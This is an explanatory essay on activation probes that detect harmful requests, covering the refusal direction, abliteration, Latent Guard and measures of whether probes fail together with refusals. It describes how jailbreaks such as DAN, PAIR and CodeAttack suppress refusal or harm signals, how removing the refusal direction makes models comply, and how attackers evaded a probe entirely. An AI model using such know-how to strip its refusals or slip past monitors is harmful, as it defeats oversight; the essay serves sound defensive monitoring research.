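# Where Harm-Detecting Probes Read a Language Model, and Whether They Fail Together with Its Refusals

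## How probes read a language model, and where refusal comes from

A harm-detecting probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) and scores how harmful a request or an answer is. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can sometimes get around this with "jailbreaks", such as rewording the request, wrapping it in a story or appending a string of odd characters. A second safeguard, which can be a probe or a separate classifier that reads the text, is meant to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

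Probes are attractive mostly because they are inexpensive to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its best probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Google now runs probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that combined probes with conventional classifiers and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

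Even if a second safeguard uses little compute, it isn't worth much if it misses the same requests as the first. Whether a probe misses the same requests as the model's refusals may depend on where in the model the probe reads and where the refusals come from.

### One request on its way through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user types "How do I poison the dog next door?", the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a small neural network called an MLP, which works on each position separately.

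Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each reads the vector and adds its own result to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the vector at token position t after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention output + MLP output.

Most probes read these vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer deletes it. A probe at a middle layer can therefore detect information that an early layer added.

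The model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, in which special control tokens mark who is speaking, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. The fixed pattern of control tokens is called the chat template. After the dog question, the template typically adds a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's turn. Llama 2's template adds nothing after the closing marker, while Qwen3's adds an empty reasoning block when reasoning is switched off. For any one model and setting, though, the same template tokens follow every request.

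To begin its answer, the model multiplies the final layer's vector at the last of these tokens by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the first token of the answer. It then appends that token to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one.

### What each position can contain

Attention in these models works only backwards, so the vector at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The dog question and "How do I poison the rats in my barn?" produce identical vectors in every layer up to the word "the", so a probe that reads one of those positions has to give both requests the same score. The first vector that can reflect the whole request is at the last request token, the final token of the user's own text.

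Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) formalize this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. If the request ends at position b and the template at position T, a representation of the whole request can exist only from b to T. The positions after b hold the same template tokens for every request, so any difference there between the request about the dog and the one about the rats must have arrived through attention.

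At position T there is a constraint of a different kind. The model draws the first answer token from

softmax( W · norm( h(L, T) ) ),

where L is the last layer, W the matrix that scores the vocabulary, norm a rescaling step and softmax the function that turns scores into probabilities. Nothing else enters the formula. If the model is about to open with "Sorry" for the dog and "Sure" for the rats, the difference must already be in h(L, T), and in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract, since W itself computes weighted sums. Researchers use this to measure a model's inclination to refuse before it has written anything. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, add up the probabilities of eight typical refusal openers.

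The argument shows where the decision must be readable, but not where it forms. The decision could already be present in earlier layers or at earlier tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deleted the template tokens after the request and found that models then refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggests that, in at least some cases, refusal forms over those tokens.

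The argument also covers only the first token, and for some models that token reveals little. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can open with "Okay" and refuse several paragraphs later. *First Token Matters* (2026) compares reasoning models' responses that ended in a refusal with those that ended in harmful instructions. In both groups, openers such as "Okay" rose to the top of the predictions in the deep layers while refusal words fell.

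### From activations to a score

The standard probe is linear. It takes one activation vector h, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is called the sigmoid. The probe flags the request if p exceeds a threshold τ. To train the probe, researchers run labelled harmful and harmless requests through the model and store the activations. They then adjust w and b, but not the model, until the scores match the labels as well as possible.

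Another way to get the weights, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the average of the harmless requests' activations from the average of the harmful requests' activations. The result is the difference-of-means direction, and a new request's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction.

Two-entry vectors can illustrate both methods. Suppose the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 2). The direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). The harmful average scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 along this direction, and the harmless average scores 0. A new request with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, much closer to the harmful average. The direction becomes a probe when it is used as w and b is set to −2.5, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The probe then gives the new request σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

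Both methods define harm only through their examples. Their weights reflect any average difference between the harmful and harmless sets, including differences in vocabulary, tone and topic. If the model refused every harmful example and answered every harmless one, the weights also reflect its inclination to refuse.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful requests, a recall of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%. Refusals also have a recall and a false-alarm rate, since models refuse some harmless requests, but a refusal is a yes or no, with no threshold to adjust.

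AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a probe's ranking across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

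A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a real service needs. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. The type of probe they chose averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe with those figures would catch 430 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a million and flag 9,990 harmless ones. Several developers therefore use a probe as a first filter, which passes doubtful cases to a slower and better classifier.

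### The refusal direction

The best-known difference of means in this field concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. At each template token and layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. For each model, they kept the candidate that controlled refusal best in a validation test, which usually came from the last template token.

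They then intervened on the models in two ways. Let r be the direction and r̂ the same direction scaled to length 1. To remove it, they replaced every activation h, at every layer and position, with

h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

which leaves nothing along r̂ and everything else untouched. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests. To add it, they replaced h with h + r at a single layer, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. The first intervention can also be made permanent by editing the weights, a procedure now known as abliteration.

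Because the interventions worked in both directions and across 13 models, they are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals. They are weaker evidence of what it represents, because the examples differed in harmfulness as well as in whether the models refused them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for something like "harm". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also challenges the idea of a single direction. It derives separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds them geometrically distinct. Yet steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction therefore still works reasonably well for controlling refusal, even if it leaves out part of the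 mechanism.

### Why a shared computation matters

Arditi and colleagues also studied a jailbreak that uses an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. The suffix reduced the activations along the refusal direction. They tested only one suffix on one model, so the result may not hold generally, but it shows how a probe that reads this direction could fail at the same time as the refusal.

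Suppose a jailbreak lowers the activation along the refusal direction r̂ by an amount c, so that h becomes h − c r̂. The probe's weighted sum then changes by −c (w · r̂). If the probe's weights w point partly along r̂, its score drops as the model becomes less likely to refuse, and the same prompt may defeat both safeguards. If w is perpendicular to r̂, this change doesn't affect the score, but real jailbreaks also alter other parts of the activations, so the score could still fall. The main reason to hope for a probe that works independently of refusal is the report by Zhao and colleagues that models also contain a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

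Shared activations are only one reason a monitor and a model's refusals might fail together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) kept the intent of requests fixed, changed their wording, and measured the effect on the model and on the monitors in front of it. The monitors were weakest where the model was most compliant, and they included text classifiers, which never see the model's activations. Softer wording can evidently mislead both safeguards even when they share no internal components, and reading the model's activations at a better position would not by itself fix that.

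A probe's designer can choose which layer and which token position to read, whether to use one position or combine many, and whether to read before the model answers or while it writes the answer. Existing probes differ on all four choices.

| Probe | Layer | Token positions | When it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, linear probe | One, chosen by cross-validation | One: the last request token or the last template token | Before the answer |
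| Kramár and colleagues | One from the middle of the model | All tokens of the prompt, combined | Before the answer |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Layer 31 of 80 | All tokens, combined in several ways, or the last token alone | On a given prompt or conversation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One, or several joined together | Every token, with scores averaged over a sliding window | While the model writes |

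Layer numbers are hard to compare across models of different sizes, so it helps to divide by the total number of layers. Layer 31 of 80, for example, is at a relative depth of 0.39. The number of token positions a probe reads can also matter a good deal. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes reading only the last token consistently did poorly and that probes using every token did best, probably because the signs of a high-stakes conversation are spread through the text. However, high-stakes conversations are a broader category than harmful requests, and the study measured only detection, which a probe can do well while still closely following the model's own refusals.

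## What it means for a probe to be independent of refusal

The case for reading a probe somewhere other than where refusal forms rests on four premises:

1. The model represents the harmfulness of a request apart from its decision to refuse.
2. Some layers and token positions expose that representation without exposing the decision.
3. Whatever defeats the refusal leaves the representation intact.
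4. A probe that reads the representation catches answered requests (harmful requests that the model complies with) at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues used this reasoning to build a detector called Latent Guard. It flags a request if the activations at the request's last token are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones.

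High detection accuracy doesn't show that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because in a standard test set the harmful requests are mostly the ones the model refuses. Better evidence comes from requests where harmfulness and refusal differ, such as a harmless question that the model refuses, and from interventions that change one without the other. Zhao and colleagues report both kinds of evidence. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction they identified could make a model classify harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how the model classified the request.

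Choosing which layers and positions a probe should read requires evidence from those same layers and positions. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were separate in one band of layers but lay along a single axis elsewhere.

To show that the representation survives, researchers have to train a probe, defeat the refusal, and then apply the same probe unchanged. A retrained probe might detect the information in a new form that a monitor already in service would miss. Researchers also need to try several ways of defeating refusal, because these work differently inside the model. *HARC* compares three jailbreaks and finds that the harm reading survived only one of them. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal direction and left the harm reading intact. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, pushed the harm reading below zero while the refusal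 direction stayed active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both.

Finally, to show that a probe catches harmful requests the model answers, a study has to measure recall on those requests alone, with a threshold set on realistic harmless traffic. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless requests, the monitors flagged roughly a third of harmless requests with alarming or jailbreak-like wording. A probe could be independent of refusal and still be of little use if it reads a representation of harmfulness that is separate and durable but too crude to tell such requests from disguised harmful ones.

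### Four senses of independence

Researchers call a probe or a direction independent in at least four senses.

| Sense | What it requires | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The probe's direction is perpendicular to the refusal direction | The cosine of the angle between them |
| Statistical | Among equally harmful requests, the score doesn't predict which ones this model refuses | Scores of refused and answered requests |
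| Under intervention | The probe still works after refusal is gone | A frozen probe, applied before and after |
| Complementary failure | The probe and the refusal miss different harmful requests | Recall on answered requests, or the number that both miss |

The angle between the probe's direction and the refusal direction is the easiest measure of independence to check, but it is also the weakest evidence. The axes on a chart of people's heights and weights are perpendicular, yet taller people still tend to weigh more. Activations along two perpendicular directions can also be correlated, and when they are, a probe that reads one direction will predict refusals that depend on the other.

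Perpendicular directions can also affect each other causally. Removing one direction from a vector leaves the vector's component along a perpendicular direction unchanged, but later layers take the altered vector as input, so their outputs may differ along both directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* by searching for a direction that was perpendicular to the usual difference-of-means refusal direction and also controlled refusal. They removed each direction in turn while the model processed 128 harmful requests, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

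They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer ℓ,

cos( h(ℓ), u ) = cos( h′(ℓ), u ) and cos( h(ℓ), v ) = cos( h″(ℓ), v ),

where h(ℓ) is the normal activation, h′(ℓ) the activation when v has been removed throughout the model, and h″(ℓ) the activation when u has. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present.

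Even a direction that meets this criterion may be involved in refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained several directions to meet it relative to the usual refusal direction and to one another. Removing any of them still made models answer harmful requests far more often than removing a random direction did. A probe that reads one of these directions could therefore pass a strict test of independence from the usual refusal direction and still be reading part of the refusal mechanism. The angle between two directions can also make them seem more independent than they are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* attributes the similar effects of its 11 distinct refusal directions to a shared core of features.

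A probe can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones after a model's refusals weaken, even if its scores track whether the model refuses. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models that had been further trained on ordinary data, which often weakens refusals. At the last template token, the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. But the harmful requests that a weakened model answered scored well below those it still refused. Cao and colleagues add that a working probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

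A probe can also survive one intervention and fail under another. Further training changes only the model, while a jailbreak changes only the request. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne found that softer wording lowered the harm reading at the last token of the request.

Statistical independence is also different from complementary failure. The text classifiers that Karne tested had no access to the model's decision, yet all four caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Conversely, a score that closely follows the decision can catch some requests that the model answers, if the threshold is low enough to include requests that the model came close to refusing.

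### Judgment and plan

Mishra and colleagues turn the statistical sense into something measurable. They write a monitor's score for a request x as a mixture:

s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + ε.

The judgment J(x) = σ(Σ w·φ(x)) is a weighted sum of features φ of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the act it asks for, passed through the sigmoid. The plan P is an increasing function of the probability that this model refuses x. The weights a and b determine how much J and P each contribute to the score, and ε is the remainder. Mishra and colleagues call a score faithful to the extent that the judgment dominates it.

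Suppose a harmful request has J = 0.9 and P = 0.9, and a jailbreak lowers P to 0.1 without affecting J. The score of a monitor with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 drops only from 0.9 to 0.82. With the weights swapped, the score drops to 0.18, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags the request. The swapped monitor also wrongly flags a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses, because J = 0.1 and P = 0.9 give a score of 0.82.

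Nobody can recover a and b from the scores, because the model forms its plan from many of the same features that enter the judgment. Mishra and colleagues instead test a consequence of faithfulness. Once the harmfulness of a request is fixed, along with how readily models in general refuse it, a faithful score should carry no information about whether this particular model refuses. For the general tendency they use the behaviour of the other models in the study. With M models in total, the consensus on a request is

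C(x) = (number of other models that refuse x) / (M − 1).

Their study has 15 models, so a request that 7 of the other 14 refuse has a consensus of 0.5. Controlling for consensus matters because any harm monitor tends to score a bluntly worded request high, and any model tends to refuse it. Without the control, the effect of blunt wording would look like coupling, meaning that the score follows this model's own decision.

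One test compares refused and answered requests that have the same harm label and the same consensus. It asks how often the refused request has the higher score, and a result near 0.5 means that the score doesn't track the decision. Another is a regression,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ y + β₂ s + β₃ C,

where p is the probability that the model refuses, y is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and s and C are in standard deviations. Each standard deviation of the score multiplies the odds of refusal by e^β₂.

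A positive β₂ is weak evidence by itself. Consensus measures how many models refuse a request but not how firmly, so it only partly controls for the general tendency to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier that never reads the tested model's activations, also has a positive β₂. Mishra and colleagues therefore compare a probe's coefficient with those of text classifiers rather than with zero.

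### Two models that disagree

Their main statistic avoids this difficulty by comparing two models directly. Take models A and B, each with its own monitor, and keep only the requests that one model refuses and the other answers. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's monitor picks out A's refusals within this set, and π(B) the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

Suppose the models disagree on four requests. A refuses only the first two, and B refuses only the last two. Both monitors score the requests 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, in that order. Pairing each request A refuses with each one it answers gives four pairs. The refused request has the higher score in three of them, so π(A) = 0.75. B answers the requests A refuses and refuses the ones A answers, so its refused request has the higher score in only one pair, and π(B) = 0.25. The two values sum to 1, and Π is 0.

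The same thing happens with any score the two models share, because whenever the score ranks a pair correctly for A, it ranks that pair wrongly for B. If B's monitor instead has its own scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, it ranks both of B's refusals above both of B's answers, so π(B) rises to 1 and Π to 0.75. A positive Π means the scores contain something specific to each model's behaviour. If one model refuses more than the other, π(A) and π(B) move in opposite directions and the effects cancel.

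Π can reach 1 in principle, but noisy refusal labels keep real values lower. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal has a Π of only 0.45 to 0.49, even though it is about as pure a measure of the model's plan as exists. That range is the practical reference for a score that reads the model's decision.

Π has two limitations. If the same persuasive framing works on every model, a shared score that falls with the framing still gets a Π of 0, so Π can't detect a plan common to all models. A score can also get 0 without measuring harm, as a count of the letters in the request would. Mishra and colleagues therefore add tests of detection and describe the results to expect for each of three things a probe might be reading.

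| Test | Harm that the wording reveals | The model's plan to refuse | Harm beyond what the wording reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement statistic Π | About 0 | Above 0 | About 0 |
| Refused against answered requests, at equal harm and consensus | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Against text classifiers trained on the same examples | Ties | No prediction | Wins |
| Against the model's refusals, at the same false-alarm rate | Ties or loses | Can win | Wins |
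| Effect of more examples labelled for harm | Improves, up to the level of text classifiers | Gets worse | Improves |

To add to what a text classifier and the model's refusals already provide, a probe must fit the right-hand column. A probe that fits the column for wording is independent of the decision, but a text classifier could replace it.

### A worked example

We can tell whether a probe and a model's refusals miss different harmful requests by counting the requests that both miss. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 40 and answers 60. Monitors A and B each flag 40 of the 100, so each would have a recall of 40% in a standard evaluation.

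| | Flagged among the 40 refused | Flagged among the 60 answered | Stopped by monitor or refusal | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 38 | 2 | 42 | 58 |
| Monitor B | 25 | 15 | 55 | 45 |
| If failures were independent | 16 | 24 | 64 | 36 |

The bottom row follows from multiplication. The refusal misses 60% of the requests and so does the monitor, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs:

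share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Here that comes to 0.36 + 0.24ρ, which puts ρ at about 0.92 for monitor A and 0.38 for monitor B. A positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but doesn't remove it, and even monitor A stops two requests that the refusal lets through.

Monitor B's overlap with refusal doesn't require a shared mechanism. Suppose 50 of the requests are blunt and 50 are subtle. The model refuses 70% of the blunt ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and a monitor flags the same percentages, independently of the model within each group. On average, both miss 4.5 blunt requests (0.3 × 0.3 × 50) and 40.5 subtle ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 50), for a total of 45, the same as monitor B's figure. A probe can therefore be statistically independent of refusal among requests of equal difficulty and still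 fail alongside it, because both fail more often on the harder requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a large effect of this kind when they attacked seven safeguards around a small open model. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include a separate guard model, differences in how easily the unprotected model complied with each harmful goal accounted for 71% of the association between failures. The problem is older than language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's work on multi-version programming, where separately written versions of a program didn't fail independently. A shared input can also link failures, and a probe and a refusal always depend on the same request. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that every reliable way of getting AI monitors to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source of evidence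 and fooled only the monitors that read it.

### False alarms and the matched-rate gain

Independent failures are easy to get if false alarms don't matter. A monitor that flags 40% of all requests at random would, on average, reach the 64 in the bottom row of the table, but it would also flag 40% of harmless requests.

Suppose the model also receives 100 harmless requests and refuses 5 of them, and that each monitor flags 5. Monitor A flags the same 5 that the model refuses, so the system with A blocks 5 harmless requests. Monitor B flags 5 different ones, so the system with B blocks 10. The system with A stops 42 harmful requests and the system with B stops 55, but this doesn't show that B is better. An operator could lower A's threshold until its system also blocks 10 harmless requests, and it might then stop more than 55 harmful ones. A fair comparison sets both systems to block the same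 number of harmless requests.

The budget matters most when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, monitor B's 15 additional catches would come with 4,995 additional false alarms, or 333 for each additional catch.

When Karne combined real monitors, most of the best pair's apparent advantage over the best single monitor came from its larger false-positive budget. The test used 344 harmful requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 and the best pair missed 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests, and the best single monitor missed only 116 when loosened to the same rate.

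Mishra and colleagues also hold false alarms equal, but they compare the monitor with the refusal instead of measuring the two together. They set the monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless requests as the model refuses. The gain Δ is the share of harmful requests that the monitor then flags, minus the share R that the model refuses. If the monitor flags a share q₁ of the refused harmful requests and a share q₂ of the answered ones,

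Δ = −R (1 − q₁) + (1 − R) q₂.

The first term subtracts the refused requests that the monitor misses, and the second adds the answered requests that it catches. Monitor A has q₁ = 38/40 and q₂ = 2/60, so its gain is −0.02 + 0.02 = 0. Monitor B has q₁ = 25/40 and q₂ = 15/60, so its gain is −0.15 + 0.15 = 0.

Both gains are zero, although monitor B adds 15 requests to what the refusal stops and monitor A adds 2. The share that the monitor and the refusal stop together is

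R + (1 − R) q₂,

which doesn't contain q₁ at all. If the model has already refused a request, it costs nothing for the monitor to miss it. Δ measures whether the monitor would be a better detector than the refusal if it took the refusal's place, which is a different matter from how much it adds. A monitor that flagged only 5 of the refused requests and 25 of the answered ones would have a gain of −0.10, yet together with the refusal it would stop 65 of the 100. So a gain of zero or less doesn't prove that a probe is useless as a second safeguard. To settle that, researchers need q₂ and the number of harmless requests that the combined system blocks.

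Both formulas also depend on what counts as an answer. Mishra and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. A refusal worded differently is therefore miscounted as an answer, and if a monitor flags the request, the flag counts as a catch even though the model refused. Judging whole replies is slower but avoids much of this error.

Counts like these also compare the monitor and the refusal on the same prompts, but an attacker who knows about the monitor can write new ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities: how often two safeguards miss the same prompt, whether an attacker can reach the same harmful goal past each safeguard with prompts tailored to it, and what gets through when the attacker targets the whole system. They show that measuring one doesn't determine the others. In their tests, a linear probe at a middle layer separated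 harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attack prompts once the attacker took the probe into account.

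## The last request token and the last template token

The vector at either token can reflect the whole request, and only the fixed tokens of the chat template lie between the two positions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues argue that the last request token mainly encodes harmfulness and the last template token mainly encodes refusal. If they are right, a designer can make a probe more independent of refusal by moving it back a few tokens.

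### Where the model's mistakes fall

Zhao and colleagues sorted requests without jailbreaks into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. At each layer, the activations for refused harmful requests and answered harmless requests formed two clusters, which served as reference points. The other two groups contain the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. For each mistake, the researchers measured which cluster its activations were closer to.

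| Group | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The mistakes lay near equally harmful requests at the last request token, but near requests that had received the same response at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, which in Llama 2 were every template token and the three tokens before the template. The last request token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the side matching their true harmfulness in every model.

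Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the result at the last template token. The activations there might still represent harmfulness, but the model might have misclassified harmful requests as harmless. It would then answer those requests, and their activations would lie near the harmless cluster, as observed. Sorting requests into groups can't rule this out, so the researchers turned to interventions.

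They also used the clusters to score each jailbreak prompt for harmfulness at the last request token and for refusal at the last template token, according to which cluster it was closer to. The refusal scores were negative overall, while the harmfulness scores stayed high for only some jailbreaks. A second safeguard needs this pattern, but in *HARC* the rewriting attack PAIR did the reverse. Mishra and colleagues also cite Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, who found that effective jailbreaks suppress the representation of harmfulness.

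### Steering and the reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues compute the harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the last request token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. A single harmfulness direction therefore averages over categories and may fit some of them poorly.

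Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to the activations of harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. If a model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful, strengthening that representation should also cause refusals. Ordinary steering therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two directions.

Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task to pull the two directions apart. It works in three steps:

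1. They put the request inside a question about it, such as "User wants to make a cake. Could this user prompt cause harm?", and instruct the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.
2. They record the model's reply without any intervention. It is "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
3. They add or subtract one of the directions and see whether the reply changes.

Normally, a high harm reading and a push towards refusal both lead to a reply like "Sorry". Here they should lead to opposite replies, because the correct reply to a harmful request is "Certainly", while the natural way to refuse is "No".

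| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The paper concludes that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction triggers refusal wording, usually without changing that judgment.

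A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post asked whether the "refusal rate" in the plot of these results was simply the share of "No" replies, and they confirmed that it was. The reader pointed out that a model that replies "No" has answered the question, whereas a true refusal would mean declining to answer. By that reasoning, the refusal direction had failed to cause a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction's name mainly describes its function, and that it may work in a shallow way, by drawing out words that the model uses to refuse. They added that if the prompt didn't ask for "No" or "Certainly", steering could have mixed results. The model might ignore the question and decline, or it might still say something like "No".

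The model's "No" for the cake is poor evidence that refusal steering leaves its judgment of harm unchanged. When the refusal direction is added, the model also answers "No" when asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, probably because the direction makes the word "No" more likely whatever the question is. If so, the model would answer "No" for the cake even if the direction had also raised its estimate of the cake's harmfulness.

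The other half is more convincing. The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". A push towards words of refusal wouldn't do that, and a push towards agreeable words wouldn't make the model refuse ordinary requests, as this direction also does. This is good evidence for premise 1, that the model represents harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse, but it doesn't show how accurately a probe could read that representation on difficult requests.

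### Latent Guard

Latent Guard turns the clusters at the last request token into a detector. Let h(ℓ) be a request's activation there after layer ℓ, and let μ⁺(ℓ) and μ⁻(ℓ) be the average activations of harmful and harmless training requests. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, who rebuilt the detector, the score is

S(x) = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ cos( h(ℓ), μ⁺(ℓ) ) − cos( h(ℓ), μ⁻(ℓ) ) ],

where the sum runs from ℓ = 0, the token's vector before the first layer, to the last layer L. Latent Guard flags the request if S(x) is zero or more.

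The earlier example with two-entry vectors had a harmful average of (3, 1), a harmless average of (1, 2) and a new request at (2.5, 1). The request's cosine with the harmful average is about 1.00 and its cosine with the harmless average about 0.75, so this layer contributes 0.25. If the model had only one other layer, and it contributed −0.05, the score would be 0.10 and Latent Guard would flag the request.

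The score averages over every layer, including some that carry little information about the request. At ℓ = 0, attention hasn't yet moved information between positions, so two requests that end in a question mark have the same vector at the last request token. Mishra and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' argument that a difference of means at this token can reflect vocabulary rather than harm.

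Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with the text classifier Llama Guard 3 on test cases that included three kinds of jailbreak (adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates), harmless requests that the model refused, and harmful ones that it answered. They described Latent Guard as comparable or better across the jailbreaks. On persuasion prompts with Qwen2, its accuracy was 75%, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

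Later tests have revised that 2025 claim. When every prompt in a test is harmful, accuracy equals recall, so a detector can score well by flagging almost everything. Mishra and colleagues compared the two detectors at equal false-alarm rates, and Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful requests than Latent Guard with all 15 models.

The training examples also make it hard to separate harmfulness from refusal. The basic recipe uses 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered, so the two coincide perfectly. Zhao and colleagues tried to weaken this correlation by drawing examples from a pool that also included some harmful requests the model had answered. But aligned models answer almost none of the requests in the two benchmarks that supply the harmful examples. When Mishra and colleagues repeated the procedure with 15 models, 14 of them had still refused at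 least 95% of their harmful examples.

Therefore only the position Latent Guard reads, not the examples, can make it detect harm rather than refusal. When Mishra and colleagues applied the same formula and 200 examples at the last template token, the detector performed no better or worse than an ordinary refusal direction.

### The experiment without the template

Zhao and colleagues chose these two positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests once the template tokens were gone. Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models and had a language model judge the outputs. Without the template, the sequence has no marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the models often stopped producing coherent answers. Across models, the judged coherence of the output largely accounted for the fall in refusals:

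change in refusal rate = −0.836 + 0.826 × coherence, with R² = 0.88.

The formula predicts almost no change for a model whose outputs stay fully coherent (a coherence of 1), and a fall of about 84 percentage points for one whose outputs are all incoherent.

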